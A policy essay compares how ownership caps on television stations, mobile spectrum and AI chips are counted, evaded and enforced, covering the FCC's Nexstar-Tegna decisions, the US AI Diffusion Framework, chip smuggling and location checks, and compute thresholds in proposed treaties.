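In 2014 the FCC decided to count a broadcaster as an owner of another station in its market if the broadcaster sold more than 15% of that station's advertising time. The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018) records that the agency then repealed this rule. A federal appeals court threw out the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021.

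When Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, bought a rival in 2019, it sold the New York station WPIX to stay under the national cap. New York has about 6% of the country's television households. A smaller company, Mission Broadcasting, bought WPIX the next year, and Nexstar ran it under one of these agreements. In March 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar really controlled the station and proposed fines of about $1.8 million for the two companies. The FCC took more than three years to reach this conclusion about one station, and officials had to examine the contracts and daily operations.

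### The Nexstar and Tegna merger

In November 2025 Nexstar applied to take over Tegna, another large station owner, for $6.2 billion. The combined company would reach more than 80% of households, according to a critical statement on the FCC's website. Even if all its stations had qualified for the UHF discount, it would have counted as reaching more than 40%, which is still above the cap.

The FCC's Media Bureau instead waived the cap when it approved the deal on 19 March 2026, citing growing competition from large media and streaming companies (The Desk, *FCC says it granted ownership rule waivers to approve Nexstar-TEGNA deal*, 2026). Nexstar completed the purchase the same month. Opponents asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the approval, but it refused on 9 July (Broadband Breakfast, *D.C. Circuit Tosses Challenges to FCC Approval of the Nexstar-TEGNA Merger*).

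On 6 August the commissioners voted 2–1 to abolish the cap and judge each deal on whether it serves the public interest. The FCC (2026) argued that streaming services now reach over 80% of American adults without any limit, so a cap on broadcasters alone puts them at a disadvantage. That is a fair point about the market, but who had the authority to end the cap is a separate question.

The legal dispute is over whether the 2004 law lets the FCC change the cap. The FCC reads the law as an instruction to change a rule, and argues that an agency with power to modify its rules can modify them again later. Ten cable industry groups reply in the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026) that Congress fixed the figure at 39% and removed every means of changing or waiving it. Cable companies pay broadcasters to carry their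 stations and expect larger owners to charge more. Commissioner Gomez, who dissented, called the repeal "unlawful on its face" in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026).

Andrew Jay Schwartzman, a communications lawyer quoted in Axios' *FCC ownership cap vote faces legal challenges* (2026), gives the FCC a better than even chance of losing. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, also doubted that the agency could act without Congress. The FCC (2026) published the repeal on 12 November, and it takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. Jacobson's *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (2026) reports that opponents have sued in two appeals courts and asked one to suspend the order.

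Antitrust law, not the cap, has kept Nexstar and Tegna operating separately. A group of states and the satellite company DirecTV sued to stop the merger, and a federal judge ordered Nexstar to keep Tegna independent until the case ends. Nexstar put its own executives on Tegna's board anyway, and the judge made them leave. An appeals court heard arguments about the order on 17 November (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*).

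If Nexstar loses, it may have to sell Tegna's stations. Schwartzman expects them to sell for considerably less than Nexstar paid, because Tegna's shareholders already have their money and its top executives have left. A regulator that wants to enforce a ceiling has to refuse the purchase before it closes, because a sale becomes harder, and the owner's case against it stronger, with each month that passes after that.

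### The limit on mobile spectrum

Mobile phone companies need radio frequencies that nobody else in the area is using, and the FCC licenses these in blocks measured in megahertz. In 1994 it set aside about 180 megahertz for mobile service and barred any company from holding more than 45 in any one area, which left room for at least four competitors everywhere.

A stake of 20% or more in a company with a licence counted as ownership of all its spectrum. For some small businesses and rural telephone companies, the threshold was 40%. The FCC multiplied percentages along a chain of companies. If company A owned 40% of B, and B owned 40% of a licence holder, A's stake in the licence holder was 16%, so the spectrum did not count toward A's limit. But if A owned 60% of B, it controlled B, so the FCC treated B's whole 40% as A's, and the spectrum counted.

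The rule also covered companies that managed another company's network under contract, if they could decide or strongly influence its services or prices. This closed the loophole that television broadcasters exploited through service agreements.

Officials found the cap easy to enforce. Every block of spectrum in every area had a licence, and anyone could look up the holder in a public register. Transmitting without a licence was illegal, and radio equipment can locate an unlicensed transmitter. A company needed the FCC's approval to take over a licence, so the agency could make it sell any spectrum above the cap as a condition of a merger. Other phone companies usually wanted to buy it, and nobody had to calculate what the spectrum was worth.

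The FCC dropped the cap because it thought the cap had achieved its purpose. By 2001 most Americans could choose among at least five mobile companies, and the companies wanted more spectrum for data services in crowded cities. That November the FCC raised the limit to 55 megahertz and decided to end it on 1 January 2003. Commissioner Michael Copps objected that the change was more about allowing mergers than about a shortage of spectrum.

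Since then the FCC has reviewed deals one at a time using a "screen". If a merger would give a company more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area, officials look more closely at competition there, but they may still approve the merger. The screen began at 70 megahertz in 2004 and rose to 95 three years later, when the FCC added another band to the total.

The United States had six national mobile companies when the cap ended. Mergers reduced them to four by the end of 2005 and three in 2020. Case-by-case review had some effect, since the FCC made companies sell spectrum in particular cities. Some of these mergers might have gone ahead under a cap, with larger sales of spectrum. But the review set no minimum number of companies, while the 45-megahertz limit had guaranteed room for at least four in every market.

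### Who counts as an owner

Any ownership threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a stake counts only from 20%, five holders can own 19% each, or 95% of the company together, without the law treating any of them as an owner.

Suppose a law limits each company to 100,000 AI chips. Five developers own 100,000 each, and each buys 19% of a sixth company that also owns 100,000. An investment fund that takes no part in running the companies owns 5% of each of the six. Whether any of these owners exceeds the limit depends on the attribution rule, which sets how a company's chips count toward its shareholders' totals.

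| Attribution rule | Chips counted for each developer | Chips counted for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of 20% or more count in full | 100,000 | 0 |
| Every direct stake counts in proportion | 119,000 | 30,000 |
| Stakes of 5% or more count in full | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Stakes of 20% or more count in full, adding together holders who cooperate | 200,000 | 0 |

The first rule does not count the developers' joint venture at all. A 5% threshold counts it but also puts the fund at six times the limit, although the fund controls nothing. American broadcasting rules address this by counting most voting stakes from 5% but those of passive institutions only from 20%. Proportional counting treats the joint venture and the fund more sensibly, but it understates the control of founders with super-voting shares. A founder with 10% of the stock and 60% of the votes would be counted as owning only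 a tenth of the chips.

Adding together the holdings of owners who cooperate works best here, provided officials can prove the cooperation. Britain's takeover rules make proof easier. Anyone who reaches 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy the rest of its shares, and the rules presume that certain people, such as close relatives and companies in the same group, are acting together unless they show otherwise. A cap on AI assets could presume the same about developers that share directors or have exclusive contracts with one another. Presumptions like these would have caught the small cross-holdings of Japan's regrouped companies and India's gifts of land to cousins, though probably not land registered in servants' names.

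### What made a ceiling enforceable

| | Indian farmland | American television | American mobile spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Often outdated village records | A licence for every station | A licence for every block |
| Unit | Acres, adjusted for water and crops | Households, halved for UHF stations | Megahertz |
| Main gap in the ownership rule | Adult sons and nominees | Service agreements | Stakes just under 20% |
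| How the limit gave way | Exemptions and evasion | A waiver, then repeal | Repeal |

The spectrum cap had the best register, the simplest unit and the broadest ownership rule, but it worked only as long as the FCC wanted it to. Congress could write a cap into law and forbid waivers, but that may not be enough, since the cable groups say it did so for broadcasting in 2004. A cap would be safer if state governments and affected customers could also sue to enforce it. The lawsuits now holding up the Nexstar merger came from a group of states and from DirecTV, which pays broadcasters to carry their stations.

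### Compute quotas

Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Harms*, a survey of the dangers of language models, that antitrust scholars want "compute quotas", modelled on the telecoms industry's spectrum caps, to "curb monopolistic control". The proposal doesn't specify a limit, a unit of measurement or who counts as an owner.

It is unclear which scholars, if any, proposed compute quotas. Chen and colleagues cite two works for the idea, neither of which appears to be by antitrust scholars. One, by U. Baresi, concerns AI and injustice between places, and the other, by P. Hager and colleagues, is a medical article about how well language models make clinical decisions. The same passage attributes a suggestion for "regulatory caps" on computing to an essay by someone named Khan, but the reference leads to a survey of robotics. These citations do not support treating compute quotas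 as an established position in competition law.

Like spectrum, chips can be counted, and a company that holds most of them can keep rivals out. But the FCC decided how much spectrum was available for mobile service and issued every licence, so it always knew the total. Chips are made and sold by private companies, and the total grows every month. A cap of 100,000 chips might be a large share of the market one year and a small share a few years later. A 10% cap would require officials to know how many chips everyone else has.

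Better algorithms also let the same chips do more, so a developer could train better models every year while staying within the same quota. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal for checking the customers of cloud companies, warned that such improvements might force regulators to lower a fixed computing threshold. Spectrum has a milder version of this problem, since newer phones send more data over each megahertz. But that improvement did not let a company serve customers on frequencies it had no licence for, whereas a developer needs no licence to use the chips it already owns.

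## Limits on how many AI chips a country or company may hold

In January 2025 the United States issued the closest thing yet to a government cap on compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import and where large cloud companies could install theirs. The bureau, which controls American exports, dropped the limits four months later, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. But any compute cap needs rules for counting chips and deciding whose they are, and the framework had detailed rules for both.

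### Why chips are easier to limit than wealth

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and chips, and only the chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument for controlling chips that later proposals rely on. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, officials can measure a chip's computing power, and very few companies can make the chips.

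Production of advanced AI chips is so concentrated that officials could compile a nearly complete list of them, whereas wealth-tax offices have no such list of the assets they tax. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Officials with access to those companies' delivery records would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them.

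Sastry and colleagues also warn that some dangerous AI systems need little computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, so their argument supports limiting very large holdings more than it supports counting every chip.

### How the Framework counted chips

The bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP) because a simple count would treat an old chip and a new one as equal. TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

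Under the US rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had no national limit. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused chips. Every other country, from India and Brazil to Poland and Switzerland, could import chips with a combined TPP (total processing performance) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) converts this into roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as many, or 100,000 according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

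| Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A country outside the favored group, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| An approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| An approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

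The country limit was much looser than it looks. Chips imported before 2025 and small orders did not count, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. More importantly, a company that met American security standards could get its own limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the company's chips would then stop counting toward the country's total. A country with three approved companies could therefore have had 960,000 H100s by 2027 on top of its own 50,000.

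The bureau set percentage caps for cloud companies based in the United States or an allied country, which could get approval to build almost anywhere. Outside the favored countries, they could place no more than 25% of the AI computing power they owned, and no more than 7% in any single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

Under the Framework, an American cloud company with a million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could go outside the favored countries, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's own limit. If the company already had 25% of its chips outside the favored countries, it would have to install another 30,000 in favored countries before it could add 10,000 elsewhere. The Framework limited other countries' holdings, but it didn't limit how many chips an American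 company could own in total or hold at home.

### Whose chips they were

The attribution rule followed ownership up to the ultimate parent company. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. Approved companies also had to report any Chinese investor holding at least 1% or $1 million of their shares, whichever was lower.

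One company may own a data centre's building, another the chips, and a third may guard the site, while customers run their programs there. The bureau made the owner of the chips apply for approval. If somebody else operated the chips, the operator needed approval too.

Under the rule, an approved cloud company needed permission to train the most advanced models for customers based outside the favored countries, but it could rent those customers chips to run existing models. A Brazilian company could therefore have used far more computing power than Brazil was allowed to import.

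### Objections and withdrawal

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the limit for a whole country, 50,000 chips, was half the number in a single xAI data centre. (The article converts the limit into A100s, an older chip, but 50,000 is the figure for H100s.) The American think tank CSIS argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the limits would push countries toward openly published models, many of them Chinese. It expected particular harm to Malaysia, which was on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026.

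In *Silent Saboteurs*, the research firm Rhodium Group inferred a more self-interested purpose. It thought the government wanted to keep the training of leading models in the United States and its closest partners, and to make the rest of the world depend on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The requirement to keep half of all chips at home fits that reading well.

In May 2025 the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the Framework and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Reuters reported that month that a preliminary deal would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. G42's share for one year would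 have been twice the Framework's basic three-year limit for the whole country.

Exports to China also became easier. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. For each product, one condition capped the total computing power shipped to China at half of what American customers had bought.

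### The limit on rented chips

The administration formally repealed most of the Framework on 19 November 2026, in a rule that limits the use of chips instead of their ownership. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is needed because customers could get around the ban on shipping chips by using them remotely.

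Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

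The 12 million TPP limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres, for a total of 14,000, as long as those data centres had no other Chinese customers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it could run finished models on them. A limit on the company itself would have to count all the chips it rents across all data centres.

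### Smuggling and foreign data centres

The best evidence of how people evade chip limits comes from the ban on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers usually buy the chips through companies in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore, and those companies then send them on to China.

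Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. In December 2025 prosecutors in Houston announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with ones from a made-up brand. If each chip cost $30,000, the case involved about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the think tank's middle estimate for one year.

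Renting is simpler and has often been legal. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers there. If each server held eight chips as powerful as the H100, the engineers could use about 38 million TPP, three times the limit in the new rule.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own subsidiaries abroad. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that such purchases need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. For 18 months before that, buyers may have been able to get Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, although administration officials dispute that the rules had this gap. The Framework's rule on parent companies had covered these subsidiaries, and its uncertain status after May 2025 probably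 added to the confusion.

The effect of smuggling depends on the limit. The 140,000 smuggled chips are less than 1% of the world's total, so they would barely affect a cap on the largest companies. But they could supply 8,750 groups of 16 chips, and one proposed treaty would monitor every group of more than 16.

### Checking where a chip is

Officials could find diverted chips more easily if the chips reported their location. The Framework asked some applicants how they would prove that their chips had stayed in the approved country, and suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered a nearby secure server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

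200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometers

away. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so it cannot answer a server there in less than 25 milliseconds. A chip that answers in two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers. Smugglers can delay a reply but not speed one up, so they cannot make a distant chip look close. They could still cheat by extracting the secret key with which a chip proves its identity and putting the key on a computer near the server.

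The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way to verify their location. Like Sanders's wealth fund bill, it will expire with the current Congress unless it becomes law first. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law and give the new limit on rented chips a firmer legal basis.

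Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking and says that hidden controls would make its chips less secure. Such features also carry a real commercial risk, since Chinese officials questioned the company in July 2025 about possible tracking and shutdown features in a chip it sold there. Nvidia later developed optional software that lets data-centre owners see where their own chips are, but an owner who wants to hide chips can decline to install it. Even a perfect location check would not identify the person using the chip.

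### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI have proposed much lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and only four gave numerical limits. Anthony Aguirre wrote one of the four, and Aaron Scher, Andrea Miotti and Ananthi Al Ramiah each wrote one with co-authors. The table converts limits on computing speed into numbers of H100s, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

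| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban on hardware above | Ban on training runs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and co-authors | 16 H100s | None given | 10²⁴ operations |
| Miotti and co-authors | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |
| Al Ramiah and co-authors | None given | None given | 10²⁵ operations |

These proposals are meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so they focus on what a group of chips can do, whoever owns it. The lowest threshold is sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers and cost around half a million dollars. At 40% of their top speed, they would need five years to reach Scher's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a developer with fewer chips could hardly exceed it before somebody noticed.

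Monitoring small groups of chips would be extremely difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. In a test they cite, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public data.

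Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored site, and in the worst case governments could halt production. They worry most about chips that people already own. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be harder than any of the technical problems.

### Why a fixed limit loses force

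A limit on the number of chips weakens as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a company that replaces 100,000 H100s with as many B200s has 2.3 times the computing power without owning more chips. Setting the limit in TPP solves this problem but does not account for better training methods.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured at a threefold saving in computing each year. To keep a limit of N chips equally strict, officials would have to lower it after n years to

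N / 3ⁿ.

A limit of 50,000 H100s would have to fall below 10,000 in about a year and a half, and to about 600 after four years. Satellites can't reliably find groups of fewer than 10,000.

A hardware cap might slow the discovery of better methods, but Barnett's results suggest the cap would have to be extremely tight. He identified 36 advances in the training of two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the hardware researchers had used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, on a machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of one H100's computing power.

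The study has important gaps. Barnett counted only published experiments, not failed attempts, and could not include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI. Researchers also use more hardware every year. If the trend continues, a typical advance in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. But researchers under a cap could run fewer chips for longer, or look for methods that need less computing.

This is a problem for a treaty that relies on chip limits to hold back dangerous systems. It is fairly good for a legislature that wants to spread power among companies, because researchers at a company capped at 100,000 chips could still invent nearly everything on Barnett's list. Better methods also matter less if the aim is to stop one company from dominating, since its rivals can usually adopt them too.

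A percentage cap suits that aim better than a fixed number, since the number of chips it allows rises with the world's stock. The Framework allowed for some of this growth by raising each approved company's limit eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but it kept the country limit at 50,000 for all three years.

### Who owns the world's chips

The research group Epoch AI has tried to trace every advanced AI chip to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report its figures, which cover 20.2 million chips.

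| Owner | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese owners | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |

The named companies include the largest American cloud companies, which also rent chips to others. A 10% cap would allow each company about two million chips, so at least eight companies would have to share the 15.7 million chips.

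Officials could enforce that cap with far less information than the treaties require. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner. That would be disastrous for a treaty with a threshold of 16 chips, but a company that secretly owned all of them would add only five percentage points to its share. It would also need about a gigawatt of electricity to run them, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The largest owners also report their spending to investors, and their suppliers report sales.

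### Owning chips and using them

An ownership cap could still miss one of the largest users, Anthropic, because it rents chips. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At the price Anthropic pays for the Memphis data centre, that would rent about 2.6 million chips for five years, more than a 10% cap would let it own. The real number will differ because some of the money is for other things and prices vary.

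A developer can also rent chips from a special-purpose company set up to own them. The company buys the chips with investors' money, including loans secured by the chips, and repays the loans from the developer's rent. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging a $20 billion deal of this kind to rent Nvidia chips for five years. Developers mainly use these deals to raise money and keep debt off their own books, but the deals would work equally well for avoiding a cap on chip ownership.

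Suppose the law limits each company to 100,000 chips. A developer sets up ten special-purpose companies, takes 19% of each, and finds investors for the rest. Each company buys 100,000 chips and rents them all to the developer. If the attribution rule counts only stakes of 20% or more, the developer counts as owning none of the million chips it uses. Counting every stake in proportion would bring its total to 190,000, less than a fifth of the chips it uses.

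The obvious remedy is to count the chips a company uses, whether it owns or rents them. Cloud companies already meter their customers' use to bill them. But lawmakers would have to decide whether to limit the number of chips in use at one time or total use over a year. A company that uses 100,000 chips all year gets as much computing as one that uses 1.2 million for one month. Only the second can train a very large model in that month, so a yearly limit would miss the kind of use regulators worry about most.

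A cap on use alone would leave out cloud companies, which could own most of the world's chips while using few themselves. They would still decide who gets chips when supplies are short, which is why some reformers want to separate cloud companies from AI developers. A cap could instead count each chip twice, once for the company that owns it and once for any customer with a long-term right to use it. The Memphis chips would then count toward both Anthropic's and xAI's totals. Officials would have to read the rental contracts, as the FCC did with television stations, but contracts for 100,000 chips are far rarer than contracts for a few hundred.

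### Power for the state that keeps the count

Whoever enforces a limit on chips gains power over the people who need them. Sastry and colleagues list the centralization of power among the main risks of controlling compute, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. Under the Framework, for example, a single government set the limits for more than a hundred others and exempted itself.

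The danger depends on how closely officials watch. To enforce a 10% cap, they need to know who owns the chips and who rents them in bulk, and large companies already disclose some of this to investors. A ban on certain training runs would also require officials to know what the chips are doing, which could expose a company's research or a government's military plans. Seven of the eight treaty proposals call for on-site inspectors, and four include switches that could shut chips down remotely. A government that held those switches could disable a rival's economy or a domestic critic's business, and so could an intruder who stole the codes.

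Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting controls to industrial-scale computing, using methods that verify a fact without revealing private data, and adding legal safeguards. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a decision. If three governments each held part of the code for a shutdown switch, none could use it alone, though any of them could block a shutdown in an emergency.

Doing nothing also leaves power concentrated, since a few American companies already own most of the chips and the US government can put pressure on all of them. A cap on large holdings would reduce the companies' power with relatively little surveillance, but it would not reduce the US government's power. Other governments might accept an American limit on chips if it also applied to companies in the United States and an international body kept the register, but the Framework met neither condition.
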